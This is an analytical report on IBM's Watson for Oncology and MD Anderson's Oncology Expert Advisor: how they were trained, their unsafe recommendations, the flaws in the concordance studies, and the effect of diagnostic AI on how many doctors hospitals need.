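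The screen listed possible treatments in three colors: green for the top recommendation, orange for alternatives and red for treatments that Watson advised against. It also showed journal articles about the treatments. On the morning STAT's reporters visited, Watson recommended the chemotherapy regimen that the hospital's doctors had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. "It's fine," said Sujal Shah, one of the cancer doctors. Shah said later that the articles had given him more confidence in the choice, though he had learned nothing new from Watson.

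Watson's ranking of treatments came from its training by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. It also searched the medical literature for studies to show beside each treatment, but these did not determine the ranking. A doctor would naturally assume that they did, because DeepQA had ranked quiz answers by the evidence for them. The studies did not always support the recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended drugs called taxanes for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used them only when it had. The study Watson showed had found that taxanes helped patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, so it did not support the advice, and Kang had no way to find out why Watson had recommended the drugs.

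In such cases Watson did not give doctors the detailed record behind each option that IBM and its partners had promised in 2013. Dutch researchers planning to evaluate the product named this problem in the title of their 2018 protocol, *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*.

### Where the rankings came from

Sloan Kettering's doctors trained Watson by specifying how they would treat different kinds of patients. STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer, where five IBM engineers met with three specialists: a surgeon, a radiation oncologist and an expert in cancer drugs. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when the cancer persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not help them live longer. The doctors also considered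 more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said, "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence."

But they had to choose, and then went on to many other scenarios, some with good evidence and many without. A doctor who later saw a treatment in green could not tell from the color whether a large trial supported it or only a discussion like this one.

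Watson also was not trained on patient outcomes, such as whether people who received a treatment lived longer than similar people who did not. It could therefore at best reproduce the preferences of Sloan Kettering's doctors, and had no means of finding the "new approaches" to cancer care that an IBM sales representative advertised.

STAT compared Watson to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. The comparison is a little harsh, because MYCIN's rules also came from a few experts, and passing on good specialists' judgment is a respectable use for a computer. Andrew Seidman, who led the bladder cancer session, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and said he wanted doctors who rarely see an uncommon cancer to benefit from the experience of those who see it often.

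IBM was less open about it. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of its Watson Health division, told STAT that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Some customers were confused. K. Adam Lee, a surgeon at Jupiter, told patients that using Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed Watson held information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

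### Slow updates and American advice

After nearly six years of work, Watson could advise on seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Sloan Kettering, admitted that keeping it up to date was a struggle. Researchers had recently presented new results at a conference, and the guidelines for treating metastatic lung cancer changed within a week. To change Watson's advice, its trainers had to add both the new literature and new cases.

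Watson's reliance on people to update its ranking was an awkward weakness, because IBM had promoted it as a remedy for doctors' inability to keep up with their reading. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*, a 2019 article, reports that Watson took in about 10,000 new scientific articles a month. But a new article only added to the material Watson could display, and the ranking stayed the same until people changed the training.

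Kris later explained why Watson could not learn from the articles on its own. BigDATAwire (2021) quotes him as saying that what leads doctors to change their care "may not be the major point of the study". Software that found statistical patterns in the text would not necessarily identify the detail that mattered to a cancer doctor.

Hospitals outside the United States also complained that Watson's advice did not always fit local conditions. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that includes the cancer department at Copenhagen's Rigshospitalet, thought Watson relied too much on American studies and too little on large European ones. The hospital dropped Watson after finding that its doctors agreed with the system in only about a third of cases. Doctors in Taiwan follow the same guidelines as American doctors but often give lower doses to reduce side effects. In South Korea, the national insurance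 system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. That advice might have been medically sound, but most patients would have had to pay for the treatment themselves.

IBM said hospitals could adapt the system to local practice. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand did so because its doctors followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. But according to Nan Chen, who ran the program there, the doctors saw little point in training Watson to recommend treatments they already used.

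Chen found a better use for Watson in Mongolia, at a hospital in the capital that had no cancer specialists. Doctors there followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Chen was not a neutral source, since his company owned most of the hospital, but Watson had the most to offer where there were no specialists. Khosla had made a similar argument about India. But doctors without cancer training are also the least likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

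### What it cost and who found it useful

DiSanzo said hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. Some also paid consultants to set up Watson. For the lung cancer patient at Jupiter, Watson confirmed a decision the doctors had already made.

Other doctors found Watson useful. The vice superintendent of a Taiwanese cancer center said it saved doctors from searching the literature for survival rates. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a room with five doctors and a screen showing Watson's advice, and took home a packet of treatment options and articles. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, said Watson helped junior doctors challenge their seniors, who found it embarrassing to argue against figures everyone could see.

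The best argument for Watson came from Manipal Hospitals in India, where a board of 20 doctors discussed each difficult case for an hour after about a week's study. S.P. Somashekhar, a cancer surgeon there, said that for every case the board discussed, it had no time for five others, and that Watson's advice usually matched the board's. If so, Watson might have given those other patients something close to the board's opinion.

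These are the impressions of people who had chosen to use Watson. When STAT published its investigation, nobody had completed a study of whether patients did better with Watson. STAT did not report that any of these hospitals employed fewer doctors because of Watson.

### The internal documents

Users were harsher in private. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) described slides that Andrew Norden, Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented in June and July 2017. One doctor at Jupiter, the same Florida hospital, had told IBM that the product was "a piece of s—" and that the hospital could not use it for most cases. "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision," the doctor said. That June, DiSanzo had told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took Watson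 away.

According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns that the drug can cause fatal bleeding and should not be given to patients who are bleeding seriously. A single if-then rule based on that warning could have prevented the mistake.

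Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation was part of IBM's testing and that the man was not a real patient. Norden did not report any harm to patients in the slides. Morris wrote in *Fortune* that no patients were harmed (*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, 2018), but the slides cannot establish that. A cancer specialist would probably have rejected the bevacizumab advice at once, so the danger was greater in hospitals without one.

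Norden mainly blamed the training. One or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, which describe invented patients. The number of cases ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had asked a statistician how many Watson needed. If treatment depended only on four stages of the disease, three possible histories of earlier treatment, two age groups and two possible results of a genetic test, there would be 48 combinations, and 106 cases would provide only about two for each. Norden also wrote that some of Watson's advice differed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which American cancer doctors often consult.

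Sloan Kettering defended the made-up cases. It said the team had used the cases of past patients in 2014, but IBM decided that made-up ones worked better, partly because old records show what doctors prescribed before the latest research. Jonathan Chen, a doctor and researcher at Stanford, wanted proof that the made-up cases resembled real patients. Other experts told STAT that such cases might work well if they were realistic.

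IBM's statements to customers are harder to defend. In February 2017, IBM said in product information on its website that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said Watson had taken in all of Sloan Kettering's data, including "historic patients and results".

Norden also worried about testing the product. In 2017 he had told STAT that a clinical trial was unnecessary, asking whether anyone had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes. His slides suggest he was less confident. He wrote that IBM's existing studies made negative findings unlikely, that the product as designed would probably not improve the quality of care or save money, and that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best". He proposed remedies, including using more cases and basing Watson's advice on standard guidelines.

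IBM replied that 230 hospitals were using the product and that the company had released 11 new versions in the past year, adding national guidelines for several cancers. A 2021 study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, describes Watson as incorporating the Network's guidelines, so IBM seems to have taken at least part of Norden's advice.

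### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson's own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, never went into regular clinical use. Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project, wanted it to read a patient's record and the medical literature, suggest treatments and find suitable clinical trials. It was eventually meant to give cancer doctors elsewhere the same quality of advice that MD Anderson's patients received. In August 2014, the Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* compared the project to the first moon landing.

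According to CIO, a trade publication for technology managers, MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The team started with myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of disorders in which the bone marrow does not make enough healthy blood cells. Eight months later it added five types of leukemia, and two years after that it added lung cancer, which required knowledge of different drugs, tests and trials. The center extended the contract 12 times.

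For a while the system impressed the doctors who tried it. In the *Washington Post* article *Watson's next feat?*, Cha (2015) described it as a new colleague of the leukemia center's trainee doctors, who had to summarize patients' records for senior staff each morning. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, a 2017 article, quotes Koichi Takahashi, an assistant professor there, as saying of the system's summaries, "He beats me."

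Chin gave STAT a less favorable account. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to extract the important facts from medical records, which were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. She said this was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Takahashi may still have been right about the summaries he saw, because software can summarize most patients' records well and still miss the one fact in another patient's record that rules out a drug.

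Even if the reading had worked, Chin said, the project had too few patients to learn from, which she called a showstopper. She wanted to find groups of people who responded to a treatment or suffered particular side effects. A hospital might have 10,000 patients with lung cancer, but the groups get small quickly when researchers divide them by stage, mutation and treatment. She needed records from many hospitals and had no way to combine them.

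In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its electronic health record system, ClinicStation, with one from Epic. The team had run its pilots on ClinicStation and never connected the Oncology Expert Advisor to Epic. IBM ended its support for the advisor on September 1, 2016. The agreement then in force described the advisor as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited its use in treating patients, except for testing.

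The change of record system may explain why the project stopped when it did, but not why nobody had tried the Watson system outside MD Anderson in the previous four years. The plan included pilots at two other hospitals. Chin told the university's auditors that security reviews had delayed them. Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, notes that the university's governing board had approved the pilot phase in February 2014, which left 30 months for the reviews. He guesses, plausibly, that other hospitals did not want to upload confidential records to IBM's computers.

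### What the auditors examined

The auditors published their report on January 31, 2017, and the project became Watson's most famous failure. It had cost $62.1 million. According to Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*, which draws on *Forbes*, $39.2 million of this went to IBM and $21.2 million to the consulting firm PwC. MD Anderson had spent almost all of it without its board's approval. The auditors reviewed six purchases worth $51.4 million that it had made without competing bids, and found that two lacked the required formal justification. They also criticized Chin for signing a contract document without authority and for paying invoices from contractors who had not provided the services described in their contracts.

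The auditors did not test the Oncology Expert Advisor. They wrote that nobody should read their report as an opinion on the software's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. The report is good evidence that MD Anderson managed the contracts badly and got no usable system for its money, but it does not establish how well the software worked.

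In its defense, IBM said the auditors had assessed purchasing, "not the value or functionality" of the system, and pointed out that their report mentioned 90% accuracy in lung cancer. An IBM spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the pilot was a success, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. But a pilot can succeed without producing a system that doctors may use on patients, and IBM had agreed that Watson was not ready for that.

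Chin, who had left MD Anderson in April 2015, also disagreed that the project had failed. "It is a success technically," she said in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She thought the rules for buying computer equipment did not apply because the project was an experiment. In The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017), she explained that donors had paid for it because it was too risky for ordinary research grants. She said that signing the document was a genuine mistake, and that the contractors had delivered their work, though not exactly as the contracts had described 18 months earlier.

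The university's chancellor, William McRaven, agreed that goals shift in research, but wrote that the project's records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised ones. Chin's claim of technical success therefore remains unproven, though not refuted. Ronald DePinho, MD Anderson's president and Chin's husband, told staff the center had put the project on hold to develop "a more mature commercialization plan", and he resigned soon afterwards.

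### Technology, data, management and marketing

Better software would have solved some of these problems but not others. Language technology at the time could not read medical text reliably. This badly hurt the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was designed to work from medical records, but affected Watson for Oncology less because people could type in the facts. Other companies had the same difficulty. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who said that language software had improved enormously in five years but was "still incredibly worse than humans". That limitation gave no reason to think that computers would never read medical records well.

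Even a program that read perfectly would have lacked data. It could not have shown the bladder cancer specialists which treatment was best, because nobody had run the necessary trials. Patient records could also be incomplete. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, gives the example of a man with lung cancer who goes to another hospital with breathing trouble. His cancer doctor's system may contain nothing about the visit.

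IBM's managers made matters worse by choosing such a hard task. Martin Kohn, who had promoted Watson to doctors for IBM Research, told Lohr (2021) that he had recommended starting with a narrower task, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. Current and former IBM employees told Lohr that most of the company's top executives came from sales and services, and that people who had built products might have seen how specialized the quiz machine was.

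The partners also misunderstood one another. Norman Sharpless, who led the cancer center at the University of North Carolina, recalled that its doctors and IBM's engineers "talked past each other for about a year". *IBM Watson at MD Anderson Cancer Center*, a Harvard Business School case study (Greenstein, Martin and Agaian, 2020), found that the tool needed to fit more closely into the way the hospital worked.

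Some observers thought the main problem was marketing. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, the journalist David Freedman wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that IBM was "choking on its own hype", but did not think Watson's shortcomings meant the technology was flawed. In *The Shaming of Watson* (2018), Selanikio argued that the product was solving problems and improving every year, and asked why everyone treated it as a failure. They have a point, because Watson would have disappointed fewer people if IBM had described it as a program that finds relevant studies and passes on Sloan Kettering's preferences.

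More modest advertising would not have corrected the bevacizumab recommendation or connected MD Anderson's system to Epic. The marketing also did practical damage, because doctors who believed Watson drew on expertise from around the world had no reason to allow for the bias of the few New York specialists whose opinions they were getting.

### The retreat

By 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and customers had ended or reduced their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M. IBM had spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and scans from hundreds of millions of patients. Watson Health, a division IBM created in 2015, brought in nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit.

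IBM stopped offering Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. It also discontinued Watson for Genomics, which had grown out of the work in North Carolina and suited the technology better. The genomics product searched thousands of papers for the mutations in a patient's tumor and sometimes found treatments that doctors might have missed, but Lohr reports that it was not useful or flexible enough to sell well.

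On January 21, 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of what remained of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners (Francisco Partners, 2022). The announcement listed medical databases, the drug reference service Micromedex and software for handling scans, but not Watson for Oncology. IBM said it wanted to concentrate on cloud computing and AI for businesses in general. The companies did not disclose the price, but Ridley (2022), in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, gave a reported figure of $1 billion or more and noted that IBM was keeping the core Watson technology. In June 2022 Francisco Partners named the new company Merative.

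## What the tests of Watson for Oncology measured

Most of the public research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's recommendation matched the doctors'. IBM advertised rates as high as 96%, while a hospital in Copenhagen rejected the product after reportedly finding about 33%. Much of that gap comes from different ways of counting a match. Even if everyone counted matches the same way, concordance would not show whether Watson's advice was right or helped patients.

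### The breast cancer study at Manipal

The best-known study came from Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, India, where a tumor board of 12 to 15 specialists met weekly to choose treatments. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the board's decisions on 638 breast cancers with Watson's advice on the same cases. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked for IBM or had retired from it, and another, Edward Shortliffe, had helped build MYCIN.

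The study worked like this:

1. The researchers took cases that the board had decided between 2014 and 2016. They left out four uncommon types of breast cancer that Watson had not learned to treat.
2. Two senior trainees read each patient's record and typed the relevant facts into Watson. According to Healio's *IBM Watson for Oncology platform highly concordant with physician recommendations* (2016), the people entering the data did not know what the board had discussed.
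3. Watson sorted the possible treatments into green, orange and red.
4. The researchers counted a match if the board's treatment was in either green, Watson's recommendations, or orange, its alternatives.

Enrico Coiera, who wrote a textbook on health informatics, went through the paper step by step in *Journal Review* (Coiera, 2018). He pointed out that the trainees may have done the hardest part of the work by finding and interpreting the facts. Nobody checked whether the two trainees would have entered the same case the same way.

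He also objected to counting the orange group. Watson put the board's treatment in the green group in only 46% of cases, and adding orange raised this to 73%. The paper did not report how many treatments Watson usually listed in orange, and a long list is likely to include the board's choice by chance. If ten treatments were plausible for a patient and Watson picked five at random, it would include the board's choice half the time.

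### From 73% to 93%

Treatments had changed since 2014, so in 2016 the researchers asked the board to reconsider every case in which it had disagreed with Watson. The review was blinded, which should mean the board did not see Watson's advice. Hagen (2016), in *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*, reported that the board changed its decision in 63% of these cases, or about 100 patients. The review raised agreement to 90% in the results presented that December and to 93% in the final paper.

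In the IBM blog post *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a Watson Health executive took the rise as a sign that Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science". That may be partly true, but Coiera noticed that the board had reconsidered only the disagreements, so the rate could go up but not down. Before the review there were about 466 matches. If the board had also reconsidered those and moved away from Watson's advice in a tenth of them, there would have been 47 fewer matches and the final rate would have been about 86%. If board members knew that only disputed cases were coming back, they also had a hint that someone disagreed with them.

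Coiera preferred the 73%, but that figure isn't a fair measure of Watson because it compares advice from 2016 with decisions made up to two years earlier. The 93% is best read as an upper limit.

The results for particular kinds of breast cancer also changed. At the 2016 presentation, agreement was 79% for cancers that had not spread to other organs and 46% for those that had. Those two numbers cannot average 90%, so they probably date from before the review. Agreement in the presentation was 68% for triple-negative cancers, which lack three proteins that drugs can target, and 35% for cancers described as HER2-negative, which lack one of them. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the study, said the second group had more treatment options, which left more room for disagreement. In the final paper, these proteins made no significant difference to agreement.

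### The 33% from Copenhagen

The Danish figure came from a small test at Rigshospitalet in the autumn of 2016. Three cancer doctors compared their own choices with Watson's on 30 cases, according to *Kunstig intelligens og innovation i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a joint report by IBM Danmark and the regional health authority, Region Hovedstaden.

| Cancer | Cases | Doctors' choice in green | In orange | In neither |
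|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lung | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Colon | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Rectal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 8 (27%) | 14 (47%) | 8 (27%) |

The Danish doctors agreed with Watson in 22 of 30 cases (73%) by the definition used at Manipal, where the rate before the board's review was also 73%. The low figure that journalists reported seems to count only full agreement. One of the doctors later told Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020, *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*) that Watson's advice matched the doctors' completely in a third of cases, was acceptable in another third and was "seriously flawed" in the rest.

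With only 30 cases, the 73% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether Watson did better or worse in Denmark than in India. The doctors also judged the quality of the advice. Watson suggested more of a chemotherapy combination called FOLFOX for a patient who had already received 11 rounds of it, had nerve damage, and had a cancer that was growing despite the treatment. The hospital had planned a larger test, perhaps with medical students, but decided after these 30 cases that it was unnecessary. It still saw promise in Watson as a reference tool and was willing to help adapt it if there was no direct cost to the hospital.

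### The pooled results

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients, all from China, India and South Korea. Seven of the studies, with 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown. The doctors' treatment was in Watson's green category for 55% of these patients, orange for 29% and red for 10%. Watson did not cover the remaining 6%. Green and orange together make 84%. The paper's summary gives 81.5% for a slightly different set of patients, but the paper's table for that set also adds up to 84%.

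Manipal supplied 1,000 of the 1,738 patients. Besides the breast cancers, it had tested Watson on 112 lung cancers (96.4% agreement), 126 colon cancers (81%) and 124 rectal cancers (92.7%), according to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*. Without Manipal's patients, the combined rate falls to about 74%.

The seven studies also exclude two bowel cancer studies from Gil Medical Center, part of Gachon University in South Korea, because their breakdowns were incomplete. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) had 69 patients, and the other study had 656. Subtracting Zhou and colleagues' totals from one another shows that the doctors' choice was in green for 340 of these 725 patients, or 47%. A 2017 IBM blog post, *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, gave a rate of 73% for the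 center, but only for high-risk colon cancer.

### Why the rates varied

Some disagreements were about which drugs patients could get. In a Chinese study of 149 lung cancer patients, which Zhou and colleagues included, agreement was 65.8%. Its researchers calculated that agreement would have been 93.2% if Watson had offered two drugs that Chinese doctors commonly use instead of Western ones. So most of the disagreement concerned Watson's list of drugs and is weak evidence about its medical reasoning. But the study excluded 33 patients whose cases Watson did not support, and counting them as disagreements lowers the original rate to 54%.

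Price also affected which treatments patients received. Watson recommended trastuzumab for breast cancers with the HER2 protein, but many Chinese patients could not afford it and had chemotherapy first.

Agreement was lowest for stomach cancer, at 58%, and highest for breast cancer, at 89%. Surgeons in China and the United States operate differently on stomach cancer, and the guidelines for drug treatment after surgery also differ. In its 2017 blog post, IBM reported 49% agreement for "certain gastric cancer cases" at Gil Medical Center.

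Doctors and Watson usually agreed less about cancers that had spread to distant organs. For bowel cancer, agreement was 75% at that stage and 91% at earlier stages. For lung cancer, agreement was higher at the most advanced stage (91%) than at the others (63%), although few of the lung patients had early cancer. Agreement at Manipal also tended to be lower for older patients. Coiera suggested that doctors may avoid aggressive treatment for an older patient who has other illnesses. One Chinese patient had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis, and the doctors treated the tuberculosis first because Watson's standard treatment could have made the infection spread rapidly.

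Agreement also varied within China, so country alone doesn't explain the differences. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement in 250 bowel cancer patients at a hospital in Shanghai. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found 66.9% in 175 patients at a hospital in Wenzhou. Even at Sloan Kettering, whose doctors had trained Watson, Hagen reported 90% agreement in one test and 50% in another.

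Some of the variation is probably chance. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports a Thai study of 590 cases. Overall agreement was nearly the same for old cases (81%) and new ones (80%), but it rose from 56% to 78% for cervical cancer and fell from 94% to 76% for rectal cancer. The cases were split across nine cancers and two sets, so each cancer's rate in each set is based on an average of only 33 patients.

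The studies also differed in the version of Watson for Oncology they tested, the data doctors entered and the patients they included. Tupasela and Di Nucci found that one study used version 17.1 and another used 18.9, and that many did not report a version. Danish doctors entered 17 facts about each patient, and a Korean team entered 13. A Korean study of 322 stomach cancers, *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, excluded people with advanced cancer that had grown despite earlier drug treatment, for whom the best treatment is often least clear.

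### Agreement, accuracy and benefit

A program can agree with doctors at a high rate without using any information about the patient. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients should get the standard treatment, and their doctors prescribe it. A program that always recommends the standard treatment will agree with the doctors in those 80 cases. It will give the doctors no new information about those patients, and it will be wrong about the 20 who need something else.

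Programs with the same agreement rate can also differ greatly in accuracy, meaning how often their advice is right. Suppose now that the doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients, and two programs each agree with them in 80 cases.

| | Doctors right, program agrees | Doctors right, program disagrees | Doctors wrong, program agrees | Doctors wrong, program disagrees and is right | Program's accuracy |
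|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Program B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60% |

Program A would be a superb adviser and Program B would be worse than none, but both would score 80% in a concordance study. Tupasela and Di Nucci make the same point with four imagined hospitals, and add that agreement on a poor treatment would give the doctors a false sense of security.

However accurate Program A is, it helps nobody if the doctors ignore it. If they follow its advice for half of the 20 patients they would have treated wrongly, ten patients get a better treatment. If that treatment saves one in five of them, two of the original 100 live who would have died. Concordance doesn't measure how often doctors correct a treatment on the program's advice or how many patients live as a result.

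IBM defended the measure in blog posts by comparing Watson to a trusted colleague, whose agreement makes a doctor more confident and whose disagreement prompts another look at the evidence. That fairly describes a second opinion, but by that standard any rate of agreement is a success. The company presented 96% as good news, said of the 45% for advanced breast cancer that "Watson wasn't wrong", and called the advice potentially valuable to the Korean doctors who agreed with it 49% of the time. Whether a colleague is worth consulting depends on how often the colleague is right when the two doctors disagree, and Somashekhar said his study had not examined who was right.

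Concordance has a modest use. If a program disagreed with specialists about simple cases, a hospital would have good reason to stop there, as the Danish hospital more or less did. Coiera called such studies a technical checkpoint on the way to a clinical trial. Researchers have since measured concordance for large language models, for example in *High Concordance Between GPT-4o and Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decisions in Breast Cancer*.

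MYCIN's evaluators used a better method in 1979, when outside specialists rated prescriptions by the computer and by doctors without knowing which were which. Specialists can be wrong too, but in such a test the computer can at least score higher than the doctors.

### The North Carolina figures

In October 2016, the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that Watson had agreed with cancer experts at the University of North Carolina in 99% of about 1,000 cases and had found something they missed in 30%. That test used Watson for Genomics, which, unlike Watson for Oncology, did not rank treatments, so the 99% is not comparable to the rates from Manipal or Copenhagen.

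The two numbers are compatible because a list can include everything the experts found and more. The university's team later reported in *The Oncologist* that the software had found additional, possibly important mutations in 323 of 1,018 patients, or 32%. Most of these mattered because they might qualify the patient for a clinical trial.

This is better evidence of usefulness than a concordance rate, because it counts what the software added. But the experts had reviewed the patients between 2011 and 2015, and the software searched later. For nearly a quarter of the 323, the new finding depended on a trial that opened in the month before the search, which the experts could not have known about. The result shows that someone should keep checking old cases against new trials and that software can do this quickly, but not that the patients joined the trials or lived longer.

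### Changed decisions, time and survival

Manipal later ran a study that came closer to measuring Watson's influence. According to COCIR, a European trade association for medical technology companies that cites IBM as its source, the board first made its decision on each of 1,000 cases, then saw Watson's advice and the evidence for it. The board had to give a reason for any change. It changed its decision in 13.6% of cases, according to the team's 2019 conference abstract. This shows an effect on doctors, but the study did not test whether the new decisions were better. The board might also have changed some decisions if it had been asked to reconsider without any advice, and only a comparison group could show how many.

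The evidence that Watson saved time is weak. At Manipal the board took about 20 minutes per case at first and 12 with practice, while Watson took a median of 40 seconds. But trainees had to read the records and enter the facts, and the 40 seconds probably excludes much of that time. A Chinese study of 30 colon cancer patients found a smaller difference, between 7.3 minutes with Watson and 15.5 for a meeting of specialists.

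*Augmentation of a minimal multidisciplinary tumor board with clinical decision support* (Ruta, Preininger and colleagues, 2021) addressed a question closer to the prediction that machines would replace doctors. British rules require a full board to review every cancer patient, which takes a lot of specialists' time. The study looked at using a smaller board with Watson to sort breast cancer cases. This could save doctors' time even if Watson did not improve any treatment, provided the smaller board did not miss patients who needed the full one.

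Two Chinese teams looked at survival. Mao and colleagues compared bowel cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice with those whose treatment did not, and found a significant difference in overall survival. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison for stomach cancer. Such comparisons cannot show that following Watson helps, because doctors depart from standard treatment for reasons that can themselves affect survival. For example, a frail patient may get a milder drug than Watson recommends and die sooner because of the frailty. Both studies also used patients whom doctors had already treated, so Watson's advice had not affected their outcomes.

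### Whether Watson needed a clinical trial

IBM's Andrew Norden, who compared Watson to a parachute, also told STAT that many accepted medical practices are not supported by randomized trials, and that bringing the best information to a medical decision was "a no-brainer". Uhn Lee of Gil Medical Center thought artificial intelligence would spread through all of medicine anyway, so hospitals might as well start early.

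Norden was right that medicine does not demand a trial of everything. But people trust parachutes without a trial because almost everyone who falls from a plane without a parachute dies. A cancer patient without Watson still has a doctor, who in most cases would choose a treatment that Watson also lists. Watson can only help in the remaining cases, and it could also do harm in them, as its advice to give bevacizumab to a bleeding man showed.

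Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, told STAT that IBM should have had to prove Watson safe and effective before hospitals used it on patients. Regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require this. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who had written a book on artificial intelligence in health care, saw a commercial reason for IBM not to seek such proof voluntarily, because hospitals were already buying the product, so a good result would add few sales and a poor one could hurt the whole company. Scientific American reported in 2017 that all but one of the existing studies came from paying customers, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

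A trial that measured survival would have been expensive. If Watson raised the share of patients alive after five years from 70% to 72%, researchers would need about 8,000 patients in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial would have been a more practical start. For example, researchers could have given Watson's advice to some tumor boards at random, then had outside specialists rate all the boards' decisions without knowing which boards had received it. A two-point improvement in survival would also have been too small for any doctor to notice from experience with Watson.

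## Whether automating diagnosis reduces the need for doctors

If machines learn to diagnose well, the number of doctors a hospital needs will depend on how much of doctors' time diagnosis takes and how many patients need care. Radiology, the specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, is the best test so far. Its images are digital, and about three-quarters of the medical AI products that American regulators have cleared are for radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also made a famous forecast about the specialty ten years ago.

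### From tasks to jobs

The number of doctors a hospital needs is the number of cases, multiplied by the hours of labor each case takes, divided by the hours one doctor works. If AI cuts the labor per case by a share *s*, the same doctors can handle 1/(1 − *s*) times as many cases. With *s* = 0.3, that is 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times as many. The hospital then needs as many doctors as before if cases rise by about 43%, and fewer if they rise by less.

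| Labor saved per case | Rise in cases that keeps the number of doctors the same |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 233% |
| 90% | 900% |

A hospital can easily absorb a small saving, but hardly any kind of medical care could grow tenfold to absorb a saving of 90%.

When AI does only part of the job, the overall saving is also smaller than the saving on that part. If AI cuts the time radiologists spend reading scans by 44%, and reading fills 40% of their day (an assumed figure), the total saving is 0.44 × 0.40, or about 18%. Cases would then need to rise by only 21% to keep everyone busy. Even software that did all the reading would save only 40% of their time.

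Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks doctors would fill the time they saved with their other tasks. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that the job will not disappear until AI can do every part of it. Even if the job survives, it may employ fewer people. If each case took half the labor and the number of cases did not increase, hospitals would need half as many radiologists. Doctors can spend longer on other tasks only if someone pays for the extra time. Autor argues that automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable, which gives some reason to expect that someone would pay.

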